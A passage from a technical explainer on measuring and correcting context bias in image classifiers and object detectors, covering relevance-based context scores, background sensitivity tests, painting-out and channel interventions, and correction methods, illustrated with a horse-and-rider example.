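Here $a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)$ is the positive attribution of concept $i$ at position $(p,q)$ in image $x_j$, and $\bar m$ is a mask that is 1 in the background and 0 on the object. The score ranges from 0, when all the positive attribution lies on the object, to 1, when none of it does.

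In classifier B, the rider channel had a relevance of 4.8 for "horse". Suppose the channel has the same relevance in a picture where the rider stands beside the horse. If 3.6 of the 4.8 units fall outside the horse's box, the context score for this picture is 3.6/4.8 = 0.75.

The formula excludes negative values so that they can't cancel positive ones. If a heatmap had 2 units on a fence and −2 on the sky, a plain sum would be zero, and the background would look irrelevant.

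The score describes where a concept's relevance lies, not how much relevance the concept has. The average also gives every picture equal weight. If a second picture gives the rider channel only 0.2 units, all inside the box, its score is 0 and the average drops to 0.375, although 72 per cent of the relevance in the two pictures together lies outside. Dreyer and colleagues reduce this problem by using only the 15 detections of a class in which a concept is most relevant. A concept can still score 1 while contributing almost nothing to the prediction, so an analyst should read the score alongside the concept's share of the relevance.

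### Three maps of a giraffe's spots

The formula works with any map that assigns values to positions, but the choice of map greatly affects the result. Dreyer and colleagues show this with channel 28 in a late layer of the detector YOLOv6, which responds to the spotted pattern of giraffe skin. They compute the channel's context score for one giraffe in a picture of several.

The activation map covers every giraffe, so the formula counts spots on giraffes outside the chosen box as background. With three equally active giraffes, the score would be 0.67 even if the detector had used only the spots inside the box.

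A latent relevance map contains the channel's relevance at each position of its grid. Because relevance starts from the chosen box, the map concentrates on the giraffe in that box. But the map is coarse: if one grid position stands for 32 by 32 pixels, a neck 20 pixels wide doesn't fill one position. The analyst also has to shrink the box or mask to fit the grid. A unit can respond to things well beyond its grid position, so a value inside the box may come partly from something outside it.

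A CRP heatmap carries the channel's relevance back to the pixels, so it is specific to the object and much finer. It gave the most precise location in the giraffe picture. It is also the only one of the three maps that works for fully connected layers, which have no grid of positions. Many classifiers, including VGG-16, contain such layers.

The drawback of this measurement is its computing time. One backward pass produces the latent relevance maps of every channel for a picture, but each concept heatmap needs its own pass. Measuring the 50 most relevant concepts of a class on 15 detections each therefore takes 750 passes per layer.

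### Context for "person"

Dreyer and colleagues used the score to search the 512 channels of the same YOLOv6 layer for background concepts that the model uses to detect people. They found concepts for kites, horses, beaches, and surfboards in splashing water. The training pictures often show people flying kites, riding horses, walking by the sea and surfing.

Horses are context here but the object for the class "horse", so the same channel could have a high context score here and a low one for "horse".

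For channels 2 and 106, how much of the concept lies outside the object differs between classes. Dreyer and colleagues describe a wave-like texture that occurs in the blankets on beds, in birds' feathers and in the water around boats. The texture is part of the object for "bed" and "bird", but part of the surroundings for "boat". If its score were 0.1 for "bed" and 0.9 for "boat", the average would be 0.5, which describes neither class. An analyst therefore needs a separate score for each concept in each class.

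### Background sensitivity

To find out whether context scores are accurate, Dreyer and colleagues compared them with a second quantity, background sensitivity. They altered the background of an object, left the object itself alone, and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. If $x_j$ is the original picture and $\tilde x_j$ the altered one, the sensitivity of concept $i$ is

$$S_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\frac{|R_i(x_j)-R_i(\tilde x_j)|}{\max\{|R_i(x_j)|,\,|R_i(\tilde x_j)|\}}.$$

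The 2022 version of the paper gives every picture the same weight, $w_j=1/n$. The 2023 version weights each picture by the concept's relevance in it, $w_j=|R_i(x_j)|/\sum_k|R_i(x_k)|$, so pictures in which the concept has little relevance have little influence.

If the rider channel's relevance falls from 4.8 to 1.2 when grey replaces the background, its sensitivity is 3.6/4.8 = 0.75, the same as its context score. A rise from 1.2 to 4.8 would also give 0.75, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. Dreyer and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which holds as long as a concept's relevance keeps its sign, but a change from 1 to −1 would give 2.

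The experiment replaced the background with plain grey, a random colour, random colour noise or random greyscale noise. Each replacement was applied at full strength and also blended half and half with the original, and the resulting eight perturbations were run on 60 randomly chosen detections. Context scores were computed with the z⁺ rule for the 50 most relevant concepts of each class.

Including the half-strength perturbations probably makes sensitivity too low to be a good standard for judging the context score. In the rider example, a half-strength perturbation might remove only half of the 3.6 units outside the box. The sensitivity would then be 0.375, and the average of the full and half-strength results would be about 0.56, so a correct context score of 0.75 would look too high.

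### How closely the two measures agree

Ideally, concepts with high context scores should also have high background sensitivity. Dreyer and colleagues measured the agreement in two ways, for three layers of each model. One is the ordinary correlation between $C_i$ and $S_i$ across concepts. The other is the root mean square deviation (RMSD), the typical size of the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(C_i-S_i)^2}.$$

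These are the results from the 2022 version, with a separate correlation for each model and one RMSD for all four:

| Measure and model | Score from L-CRP heatmap | Score from latent relevance | Score from latent activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, UNet | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Correlation, DeepLabV3+ | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Correlation, YOLOv5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, YOLOv6 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
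| RMSD, all four models | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Activation correlates with sensitivity almost as well as relevance does. Its correlation equals that of latent relevance on YOLOv5 and is at most 0.05 lower than that of L-CRP on the other three models. Its main fault is overestimation, which results in an RMSD of 0.40, compared with 0.17 for L-CRP.

A method can have a good correlation and a large error because a constant shift doesn't affect correlation. If three concepts have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and a method gives them context scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is 1 and the RMSD is 0.40. So activation may be good enough for an analyst who only wants to know which concepts to inspect first, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether more than half of a concept's use lies outside the object.

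The 2023 version adds three methods related to Grad-CAM. It also reports the figures the other way round, with a separate RMSD for each model and one correlation for all four. All values are percentages.

| Map used for the context score | RMSD, UNet | RMSD, DeepLabV3+ | RMSD, YOLOv5 | RMSD, YOLOv6 | Correlation, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 19.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 | 69.4 |
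| Latent relevance (LRP) | 21.2 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 66.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.2 | 19.3 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 43.0 |
| Spatial sensitive Grad-CAM | 25.9 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 40.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 27.8 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Latent activation | 47.6 | 35.5 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 65.1 |

Grad-CAM's errors are much smaller than activation's, but it orders the concepts badly, with a correlation of 24.7 per cent against 65.1 for activation. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the poor ordering to noise in the unmodified gradient. They also say that Grad-CAM overestimates context because it effectively rescales the activation map.

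The two versions weight pictures differently and start relevance differently for segmentation models, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Both still support the same ranking of L-CRP, latent relevance and activation. L-CRP's lead over latent relevance is clear only on YOLOv5. On YOLOv6 the errors are 16.7 and 16.9 per cent, and neither table gives margins of error. For a first pass over a large model, latent relevance maps are probably the better choice because they need far fewer backward passes.

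Even L-CRP's context scores account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in sensitivity on UNet (a correlation of 0.55), compared with 64 per cent on YOLOv5. An RMSD of 0.17 is also large on a scale from 0 to 1, so a concept with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.55 may not really differ. The scores agreed best with sensitivity in the later layers. Dreyer and colleagues explain that features there are more specialised and easier to classify as object or background.

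### Boxes, masks and the size of the object

A context score is only as accurate as the outline that separates object from background. Segmentation datasets outline objects to the pixel, but Dreyer and colleagues used bounding boxes for the two detectors. A box around a horse also contains the grass between its legs, so relevance on that grass counts as relevance on the horse. Bach and colleagues point out that the problem is worst for thin objects at an angle, such as an aeroplane taking off.

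Overlapping objects make a box even less reliable. When the rider gets back on the horse, his boots hang against its flank, inside the horse's box. In the earlier example, the rider channel's 4.8 units of relevance were 3.6 for boots and 1.2 for the helmet. If that relevance falls on the boots and helmet themselves, only the helmet's share lies outside the box, and the context score falls to 0.25, even though the rider contributes as much to "horse" as he did when he stood beside it and the score was 0.75. With a pixel-accurate mask of the horse, all 4.8 units would count as context and the score would be 1.

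An outline can also be too tight. *XC* (2022) studies detectors that locate objects in three dimensions and computes the share of positive attribution inside each predicted box. Pixels at the edge of an object often counted as outside, so the researchers enlarged the boxes by a small margin. Predicted boxes avoid the need for annotations, but if a detector draws the horse's box around the rider as well, attribution on the rider no longer counts as context.

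Context scores also depend on how annotators draw the bounding boxes. Bach and colleagues measured more context use by classifiers on ImageNet than on Pascal VOC, but found that many ImageNet boxes cover much less of the object. Part of that difference comes from the annotations, so comparing context scores between datasets may reveal little about the models.

The context score also depends on the size of the object. If a heatmap spread relevance evenly over the picture, the score would be 0.9 for a horse that fills 10 per cent of the picture and 0.4 for one that fills 60 per cent. A score of 0.5 would therefore indicate a strong focus on the small horse, but a focus on the surroundings of the large one.

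Bach and colleagues had already avoided this in their comparison of the Fisher vector model with a convolutional network. Their measure is the ratio of the average relevance per pixel outside the box to the average inside it:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}.$$

An even heatmap gives a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the object. The Fisher vector model had a ratio of 1.08 for "boat", so a pixel of background, often water, mattered slightly more on average than a pixel inside the box. The network's ratio for "boat" was 0.28. The network used less context than the Fisher vector model for most classes, but its ratio for "chair" was higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.55.

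These ratios come from image classifiers, which makes them more directly relevant than results from detectors, but they describe whole heatmaps instead of single concepts. They also answer a slightly different question. If all relevance is positive and the box covers a fraction $q$ of the picture, the share of relevance outside is

$$C=\frac{\mu(1-q)}{\mu(1-q)+q}.$$

The network's ratio for "horse" was also 0.28. At that ratio, the share outside the box is 40 per cent if the box covers 30 per cent of the picture, and 72 per cent if it covers 10 per cent. The background can therefore contribute a large share of the total even when the ratio is low. It would be sensible to report a concept's context score next to the score an even heatmap would give on the same pictures.

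### How independent the check is

Researchers measure background sensitivity, $S_i$, by altering the background of an image and measuring how a channel's relevance responds. They also compute the context score, $C_i$, from relevance, so the two measures are not independent. LRP distributes a channel's relevance over the pixels. If altering the background removed exactly the relevance located there and left the rest unchanged, $S_i$ would equal $C_i$ by arithmetic.

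The relevance that a heatmap places in the background may not equal the relevance lost when the background is removed, because the altered image produces new activations and the network's score has to be divided again. Comparing the two tests whether background relevance disappears with the background. It doesn't test whether the prediction depends on the background, and it inherently favours relevance maps over activation maps.

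The z⁺ rule makes this more serious. Sixt and colleagues showed that repeated use of the rule can produce nearly the same relevance pattern for every class. A rider channel would then receive relevance for "horse" because the rider is in the picture, even if the model used the channel only for "person". The context score would be high because this relevance would lie outside the horse. The sensitivity would also be high because the relevance would drop when the researchers covered the rider with noise. Both measures would therefore wrongly indicate that the model uses the rider channel to recognise horses.

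The reverse can also happen without any error in the heatmap. In the small constructed network with the leather and flank channels, the saddle unit needs both to be active. If the flank lies entirely inside the horse's mask and the leather is a boot outside it, the flank channel has a context score of 0. When noise covers the boot, the leather activation drops to zero and the saddle unit switches off, so the flank channel loses all its relevance and has a sensitivity of 1. The network uses the flank only together with the boot, and no measure of position can detect this form of context dependence.

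A low share of relevance on the object can also mean either that the model relies on context or that the attributions are wrong. Researchers have often used the share of attribution inside a box to judge explanation methods, assuming that a good explanation of "horse" should highlight the horse. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) does this for CLIP models, which match images with captions, and reports that middling values often came from attributions that extended to the surroundings, such as a tennis court. Those attributions would be correct if the model did use the court. Using the context score to measure a model's bias assumes that the attributions are correct, so it needs support from evidence that doesn't rely on them.

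### Applying the score to a multi-label classifier

Dreyer and colleagues did not test the score on an image classifier. A classifier does not output boxes or masks, so the analyst has to get them from elsewhere. The simplest option is to test the classifier on pictures from Pascal VOC or COCO, which already contain boxes for the classes that multi-label classifiers learn. Otherwise, people would have to mark the object in the top pictures for each concept. With 50 concepts and 15 pictures each, they would mark 750 pictures per class, or fewer if the concepts share pictures.

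Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) made a similar measurement for whole heatmaps in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. For multi-label classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, they computed the share of positive attribution inside the bounding boxes of a class. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the context score of the whole heatmap for one picture. In one of their examples, which resembles the horse and rider, a person in the picture counted as positive evidence for "bicycle".

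They also trained classifiers to keep their attributions inside the boxes. At the pixel level, the highest share inside was 55.8 per cent for a conventional ResNet-50 and 71.7 per cent for a B-cos network, a design that makes its own explanations easier to read. That left about 44 and 28 per cent outside, respectively. The two networks used different attribution methods, which may account for part of the gap between them.

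Rao and colleagues combine all the boxes of a class into one mask. This is the right choice for a classifier because its "giraffe" logit covers every giraffe in the picture, so spots on a second giraffe are part of the object, not context. Combining the boxes would remove one reason that activation overestimates context. Activation would still overestimate it wherever a channel responds to other classes, as a leather channel does to the boots of someone standing behind a horse. Activation's error for classifiers could therefore be smaller than 0.40, but nobody has measured it.

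The analyst should start relevance at one class's logit, compute the concept's heatmap, and compare it with that class's mask. In a multi-object scene, it is worth repeating this for a second class. Different context scores for the two classes don't prove that the model uses the concept differently for each, because a single heatmap can produce both scores. For example, a heatmap with 80 per cent of its relevance on the rider and 20 per cent on the horse gives a context score of 0.8 for "horse" and 0.2 for "person". The analyst should therefore check that the concept's heatmap and relevance differ between the two classes. They are most likely to differ in late layers and with a rule that keeps negative contributions.

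Other methods try to avoid annotations. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses the locations of a sparse autoencoder's activations to separate concepts that belong to a class from context concepts. The researchers compared these locations with hand-drawn regions in ADE20K, a dataset with 150 categories. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the autoencoder scored 0.399, while attention maps from two vision-language models scored 0.302 and 0.098. The autoencoder did particularly well on large regions such as lakes. Because the method is designed to find biases in datasets, its activations can show that riders appear with horses, but not whether a particular classifier uses the riders.

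*ConEx* (2026) accounts for the classifier by multiplying a map of where a concept is present by the LRP heatmap for a class, and describes the extension to multi-label classification as straightforward. In crowded scenes, though, multiplication can assign relevance to the wrong concept. At a rider's knee, a leather map would be high because of the boot, and the "horse" heatmap might be high because of the flank a few pixels away. The product would then be high for leather even if the network had used only the flank. CRP avoids this error because it follows the relevance that passed through the leather channel.

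## Testing whether the context changes the prediction

If the rider channel has a context score of 0.75 for "horse", we can reasonably guess that the classifier would do worse without the rider. This guess is about a different photograph, so the only way to check it is to change the context and run the model again.

The guess can be wrong even if the relevance scores are sound, because a model often has backup evidence, as VGG-16 did for the safe with the watermark. A small constructed example shows how this happens. Take a part of a network that adds the rider activation $r$ to the hurdle activation $h$ but never lets the total exceed 4:

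$$\text{context}=r+h-\max(0,\ r+h-4).$$

With $r=6$ and $h=2$ the value is 4, and the basic LRP rule (leaving out the constant, as before) assigns a relevance of 3 to the rider and 1 to the hurdle. Removing only the hurdle changes nothing, since the rider alone reaches the limit, so the hurdle has a quarter of the relevance even though removing it has no effect. Removing only the rider lowers the value by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. The separate effects add up to only 2, so they underestimate how much the rider and hurdle contribute together.

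### Dogs, frisbees and surfboards

Dreyer and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention on the object detector YOLOv6 after noticing that its frisbee detections relied on background channels that respond to dogs. When they removed the dog from one photograph and had a program fill the gap with plausible background (inpainting), the detector missed the frisbee.

This single picture shows that removing a dog can stop the model from recognising a frisbee, but not that it usually does. If the dog was touching the frisbee, the fill may also have altered the frisbee's edge.

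The second intervention set dog channels to zero inside the network and left the photographs unchanged. The researchers picked three background channels from the 512 in a late layer and switched them off one after another. The frisbee logit fell by about 6 per cent in photographs with a dog but did not change significantly in those without one.

A 6 per cent fall in the logit is small. If the detector converts each logit to a probability separately, a fall from 2 to 1.88 lowers the probability from 88 to 87 per cent. This is consistent with the missed frisbee, because painting out the dog removes all evidence of the dog, while zeroing three channels leaves whatever evidence the other channels carry. But the 6 per cent is the better guide to how much these three channels usually matter, and the missed frisbee shouldn't be presented as typical.

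The control pictures, which contain no dogs, show that the detector doesn't need these channels to recognise a frisbee on its own. They are weaker evidence that zeroing is harmless, because a dog channel is probably already close to zero when there is no dog, so setting it to zero hardly disturbs the network.

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the test with surfboards and people. Switching off three "person" channels lowered the surfboard score more than switching off "surfboard" channels lowered the person score. In the training data, 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person, while only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard, an imbalance similar to that between skis and people. The researchers add that people appear in far more varied surroundings, which should push the model to learn what a person looks like. They did not test the two explanations separately.

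They also show four photographs in which switching off the three person channels, fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's channels, made the detector miss a surfboard completely. Because these examples were chosen, they show how strong the dependence can get, and its general strength should be judged from the averages. All of these results come from an object detector, not an image classifier.

### Photographs with and without the companion

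Many models are available only as a service that returns scores, which rules out switching off channels. Singh and colleagues' study of multi-label classifiers needs nothing but the scores. For an object $b$ and a possible companion $z$, Singh and colleagues divide the average predicted probability of $b$ in pictures that contain both by its average in pictures that contain $b$ alone:

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{mean } \hat p(b)\text{ over images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{mean } \hat p(b)\text{ over images with } b \text{ but not } z}.$$

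A ratio of 2 means the model is on average half as confident when the companion is missing. On COCO-Stuff, they considered only companions that appear in at least 20 per cent of an object's pictures. They trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the training data, computed the ratios on the rest, and kept the 20 objects with the highest ratios. They then tested a ResNet-50 on two sets of pictures for each object, one where the companion is always present and one where it never is.

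Averaged over the 20 objects, mean average precision was 66.2 per cent with the companion and 24.5 per cent without it. The individual objects vary a great deal:

| Object | Companion | Bias ratio | Average precision with companion (%) | Average precision without companion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | Person | 2.28 | 91.5 | 2.8 |
| Skateboard | Person | 7.36 | 91.3 | 14.8 |
| Tennis racket | Person | 4.15 | 97.6 | 53.5 |
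| Keyboard | Mouse | 2.25 | 85.0 | 44.6 |
| Microwave | Oven | 2.08 | 60.9 | 35.3 |
| Toaster | Ceiling | 3.70 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

The drop in average precision for skis, from 91.5 to 2.8, probably exaggerates the problem. Average precision falls when the object is rare in the test set, even if the model scores each picture just as well. Suppose 20 pictures without skis outrank every picture with skis. Average precision is then 76 per cent if there are 200 pictures with skis, but 21 per cent if there are 10. Skis without a person are very rare, so some of the drop may come from their rarity. The bias ratio doesn't have this defect, and by that measure the model depends less on a person to recognise skis than to recognise tennis rackets.

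Comparing two sets of ordinary photographs also can't isolate the companion's effect, since lone skateboards appear from odd angles. Singh and colleagues held the number of training images for each object constant and varied the share in which it appeared alone. The standard classifier did poorly on lone objects when that share was low and improved as it rose. Because the researchers set the share themselves, this is better evidence that the training data cause the weakness, although the added pictures of lone objects also show them from new viewpoints.

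*[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* reproduced the basic gap by retraining the standard classifier on Animals with Attributes, where the labels are properties such as "white" or "ground". Average precision for "white" was 86.3 per cent on images with "ground" and 27.5 per cent on images without it. The original paper reported 85.8 and 24.8 per cent.

"Horse" is not among the 20 most biased objects. The lowest ratio on that list is 1.76, for cups and dining tables. If people appear in at least a fifth of the horse pictures, which seems likely, the ratio for "horse" and "person" should be no higher than 1.76. So this classifier may lose some confidence when the rider is missing, but probably much less than with skateboards. It would be a mistake to apply the figures for skis to horses.

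Shetty and colleagues combined the two approaches by editing pictures and comparing only the classifier's scores. Their multi-label classifier was based on VGG-19 and trained on COCO. For each object in a picture, say a keyboard, they made one copy with the keyboard painted out and other copies that each had a different object painted out. A classifier that recognises keyboards should give every copy that still contains the keyboard a higher "keyboard" score than the copy without it.

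Averaged over all classes, at least one copy with the object scored lower than the copy without it in 34 per cent of cases, and the average over the copies with the object was lower in 24 per cent. The classifier was otherwise reasonably accurate, with a mean average precision of 0.60. These results are the most direct evidence here that accompanying objects change an image classifier's output, because everything outside the painted area stays the same.

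The same researchers found that, in unedited photographs, a segmentation model's predicted "sidewalk" regions overlapped the true ones by 0.67 when cars were present and by 0.40 when they were not. Streets without cars may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the edited photographs, where removing a car made the model predict a sidewalk that wasn't there.

### Context dependence in current models

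Newer models learn from far more varied pictures than Singh and Shetty's classifiers did. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models still show context bias. They covered five families: specialist detectors, detectors that accept any class name as text, self-supervised models, models that match images with text, and large multimodal models.

They first measured how typical each pair of objects is with normalised pointwise mutual information,

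$$\mathrm{NPMI}(c_i,c_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(c_i,c_j)}{p(c_i)\,p(c_j)}}{-\log p(c_i,c_j)},$$

where $p$ is the share of COCO training images that contain a class or a pair. The value is 0 if two objects appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they always appear together and −1 if they never do. For each object they then compared pictures in which it has typical companions with pictures in which it has atypical ones, leaving out pictures with both.

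Every model family did worse with atypical companions. The gap ranged from 5.4 percentage points for the detector Co-DINO to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an image-text model. Larger models had a smaller gap but did not eliminate it, and more pretraining data did not reduce it. OpenCLIP's larger gap doesn't prove that classifiers use more context than detectors, because the two did different tasks. But it is hard to argue from this result that moving away from convolutional networks solved the problem.

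These gaps don't isolate the effect of losing a companion. A cow next to a clock lacks its usual company and also has an unusual object beside it, and either could lower the score. NPMI may also fail to identify people as typical companions of horses, because people are so common in photographs of all kinds. If horses appeared in 3 per cent of pictures, people in 50 per cent and both together in 2 per cent, two thirds of the horses would have a person with them, yet the NPMI would be only 0.07.

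COCO contains few unusual combinations of objects and no pictures of some pairs, such as a toaster with a giraffe. Gairola and colleagues therefore used an image generator to create 5,523 photorealistic scenes, showing each object alone or with up to five others. A segmentation model, SAM3, had to find every intended object before a scene could enter the benchmark, and only 44.6 per cent of the rendered scenes passed. Blinded user studies support the researchers' view that poor rendering does not explain the gaps. But if SAM3 itself misses objects in unusual combinations, the filter would have removed the hardest scenes and could have hidden part of the problem.

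Other recent work has found similar effects. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object, so the effect is not limited to absurd scenes. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors with controlled changes of context, describes the failures as suppression, in which the detector misses an object that is there. It treats one object at a time and leaves occlusion and interaction between objects to future work, although a rider on a horse involves both.

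### Whether the edits are too unnatural

Painting out a dog or zeroing a channel gives the network a kind of input it was not trained on. A lower score could mean that the network was using the removed context, or that the unfamiliar input disrupted the prediction.

A channel that responds only to riders will often be zero, since most photographs contain no rider, but a channel that also responds to trees and fences may almost never be zero. Suppose the rider channel in classifier B has an average activation of 1 in horse pictures without riders. Setting it to zero lowers the "horse" score by 4.8, while setting it to 1 lowers the score by 0.8 × (6 − 1) = 4.0. The second result is closer to the effect of removing the rider from the picture.

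An average from pictures without the companion is therefore a sensible default. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues suppressed half of the features during training, they replaced them with a running average from the last ten batches of images, partly because it was closer to the values the network would receive later. If a matching photograph without the rider exists, copying the channel's activations from it, position by position, is better still.

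Inpainted images have their own faults. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), which replaces objects in photographs to create scenes that don't make sense, slightly enlarges the mask around each object to avoid leaving traces of the original. It also found that the standard procedure works poorly on small objects, and that newer image generators are better at realistic detail but tend to be worse at producing objects that don't belong. When used to remove the rider from a photograph of a saddled horse, a generator that tends to produce likely scenes might well paint in another rider.

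Large objects are also a problem, because the program has to generate most of the picture. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30 per cent of the image.

Covering the whole background with one colour affects how the network represents the object itself. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) studies image retrieval, where a model finds pictures of the same object. It argues that in the deep layers of a network each feature draws on much of the image, so a feature located on the object also contains information about its surroundings. If the background is filled with grey, the grey becomes part of the description of the horse. The effect was larger for small objects, and it also occurred in a modern convolutional network, so it does not depend on the attention layers of transformers.

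Control edits are the best protection against these problems. After painting out the rider, an analyst can paint out a patch of hedge of the same size at the same distance from the horse. If both edits lower the "horse" score equally, the drop is not specific to the rider. The equivalent control inside the network is to switch off other channels that were just as active. Comparing methods also helps, because a badly painted patch and a channel set to an unrealistic zero would distort the network's output in different ways. If painting, channel replacement and ordinary photographs all give similar results, the edits are unlikely to have caused them.

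### A matched test for horse and rider

None of these studies reports how removing the rider from an image changes the "horse" prediction, so this has to be tested for each classifier. Dreyer and colleagues found that a segmentation model used the hurdle as evidence for the horse, but they mention the rider only as something that makes activations misleading. Shetty and colleagues could remove any of the 80 object classes in COCO, so they probably removed people from some horse pictures, but their main results don't report this pair separately.

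The constructed classifiers A and B show what to measure. Removing the rider channel lowers the "horse" score from 9.2 to 8.0 in A and to 4.4 in B, so with a threshold of 5 only B loses the horse. But this covers only one of the two possible errors. To catch the other, the test also needs pictures of the rider without the horse:

| Scene | "Horse" score in A | "Horse" score in B |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, rider and hurdle | 9.2 | 9.2 |
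| Horse and hurdle | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Rider and hurdle | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Hurdle alone | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Adding the rider raises the score by 1.2 in A and by 4.8 in B, whether or not the horse is there. In real networks, the effect may depend on whether the horse is present. In the earlier network with a leather and a flank channel, leather added 2.6 to the "horse" score when the horse was present and 0.6 when it was absent. A test that used only horse pictures would have missed this difference.

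Real photographs would be best. A photographer could fix a camera at the edge of a paddock and take the four pictures within a few minutes, with the same horse, light and hurdle. The saddle should stay on in both horse pictures so that only the rider changes. A fifth picture could show the horse with a bundle of about the rider's size on the saddle. If the score with the bundle is as low as with the empty saddle, the model is responding to the rider. If it is as high as with the rider, the model may only be responding to something on the horse's back.

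A hundred such scenes would be enough for a useful estimate. If the rider's effect varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of its average would be 0.2, and a 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.4 either way. That would be narrow enough to distinguish an effect of 1.2 from one of 4.8. The share of scenes in which the decision changes should appear next to the average, since the classifier can fail completely in a few scenes even when the average effect is small.

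An analyst who can't have new photographs taken can pair existing ones with and without riders, matching the horse's size, pose and surroundings, or can paint riders out. Painting is safer when the rider stands beside the horse. If the rider is mounted, the program has to fill in the hidden part of the horse's back, and the classifier may then respond to the filled-in part.

The test should record logits, at least for a single-label classifier. Suppose A is a single-label classifier with only the outputs "horse" and "person", and the "person" score is 9, as in the earlier example. With the rider in the image, the probability of "horse" is 55 per cent. Removing the rider lowers the "horse" logit to 8.0 and the "person" logit to 0, so the probability of "horse" rises to more than 99.9 per cent. The rider was raising the "horse" logit, but anyone looking only at the probabilities would conclude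 that he was lowering it.

The analyst can then check whether the channels that CRP identified are responsible for the effect. They choose the rider channels using pictures that are not part of the test, then replace those channels' activations in each test picture with the activations from the matching riderless picture. They compare the resulting drop in the class score with the drop from removing the rider from the picture. If removing the rider lowers the score by 4.8 and replacing the activations lowers it by 4.5, those channels carry nearly all of the effect. If the replacement lowers it by only 1, the model also uses the rider through channels that the analysis missed.

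Recording the "person" logit for the same pictures adds a check on class specificity, which the published flipping tests lack. Flipping channels that support only "person" should lower the "person" logit without changing the "horse" logit. If flipping a channel lowers both, that channel is worth examining for context bias.

### Correcting the classifier

Even after a test has confirmed the bias, deleting the responsible channel can harm predictions for other classes, as with the watermark filter. In A, it would stop the model from recognising people.

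Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same danger in *Reactive Model Correction* with an example they did not test. If a model uses the stripes of a hurdle to recognise horses, suppressing stripes everywhere would also remove a feature it needs to recognise zebras.

The method they improve on treats an unwanted concept as a direction $v$ of length one in the activations $a$ and replaces the amount of the concept with its average in clean images, $\bar a^-$:

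$$h(a)=a-v\,v^{T}(a-\bar a^-).$$

Their version applies this only under certain conditions, for example when the model predicts a class for which it is known to use the shortcut and a detector finds the concept in the image. It leaves all other predictions unchanged.

They tested it on image classifiers with photographs of skin lesions, where plasters, pen marks and reflections coincide with particular diagnoses. The table gives the accuracy on clean pictures, meaning those without such marks:

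| Network | No correction (%) | Always correct (%) | Correct only when both conditions hold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

Constant correction does so much harm because the direction for an artefact overlaps with useful features. For example, pale skin and white patches also activated the "reflection" direction. Conditional correction avoids most of this harm on clean pictures, but Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that it can still distort useful features when it switches on. It also does nothing when the detector misses the artefact. In ResNet-18, it reduced the share of relevance in the artefact region only from 9.1 to 8.6 per cent, which partly explains why the model kept much of its accuracy.

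The correction requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the shortcut in the model's mistakes. They split the activations of a trained classifier into concepts and, for each misclassified picture, compute the small change in activations that would push the model towards the right answer. If the model misses horses without riders, that change should tend to add the "rider" concept. If the model predicts "horse" when there is only a rider, the change should tend to remove that concept. Concepts that show both patterns are candidates for suppression. The search needs correct class labels, but not rider labels.

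Vitry and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that mostly show water birds on water and land birds on land. They removed the suspect concepts and rescaled the activations to their original overall size. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.9 to 63.8 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave 43.7 per cent, so the choice of concepts mattered.

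On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, accuracy on the worst group rose from 43.4 to 53.8 per cent. The random control averaged 45.4 per cent on that group, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Results on a set of coloured digits were mixed. Both main tests involve a background or an attribute, so they don't show how well the method would separate two touching objects.

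Retraining is the alternative if the training data are available. Singh and colleagues' method of splitting the features raised average precision for lone skis from 2.8 to 27.0 per cent and left it almost unchanged for skis with people, at 91.2. Discarding the training pictures that contained both objects helped lone objects about as much on average, but performance on objects with their companions fell from 66.2 to 28.7 per cent.

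Gairola and colleagues instead pasted objects into training pictures where they don't usually appear. This narrowed the gap between typical and atypical contexts by up to 23.0 points on their generated scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs. A correction that works well on synthetic pictures may therefore do little in practice, so the paddock photographs would be a better final test.

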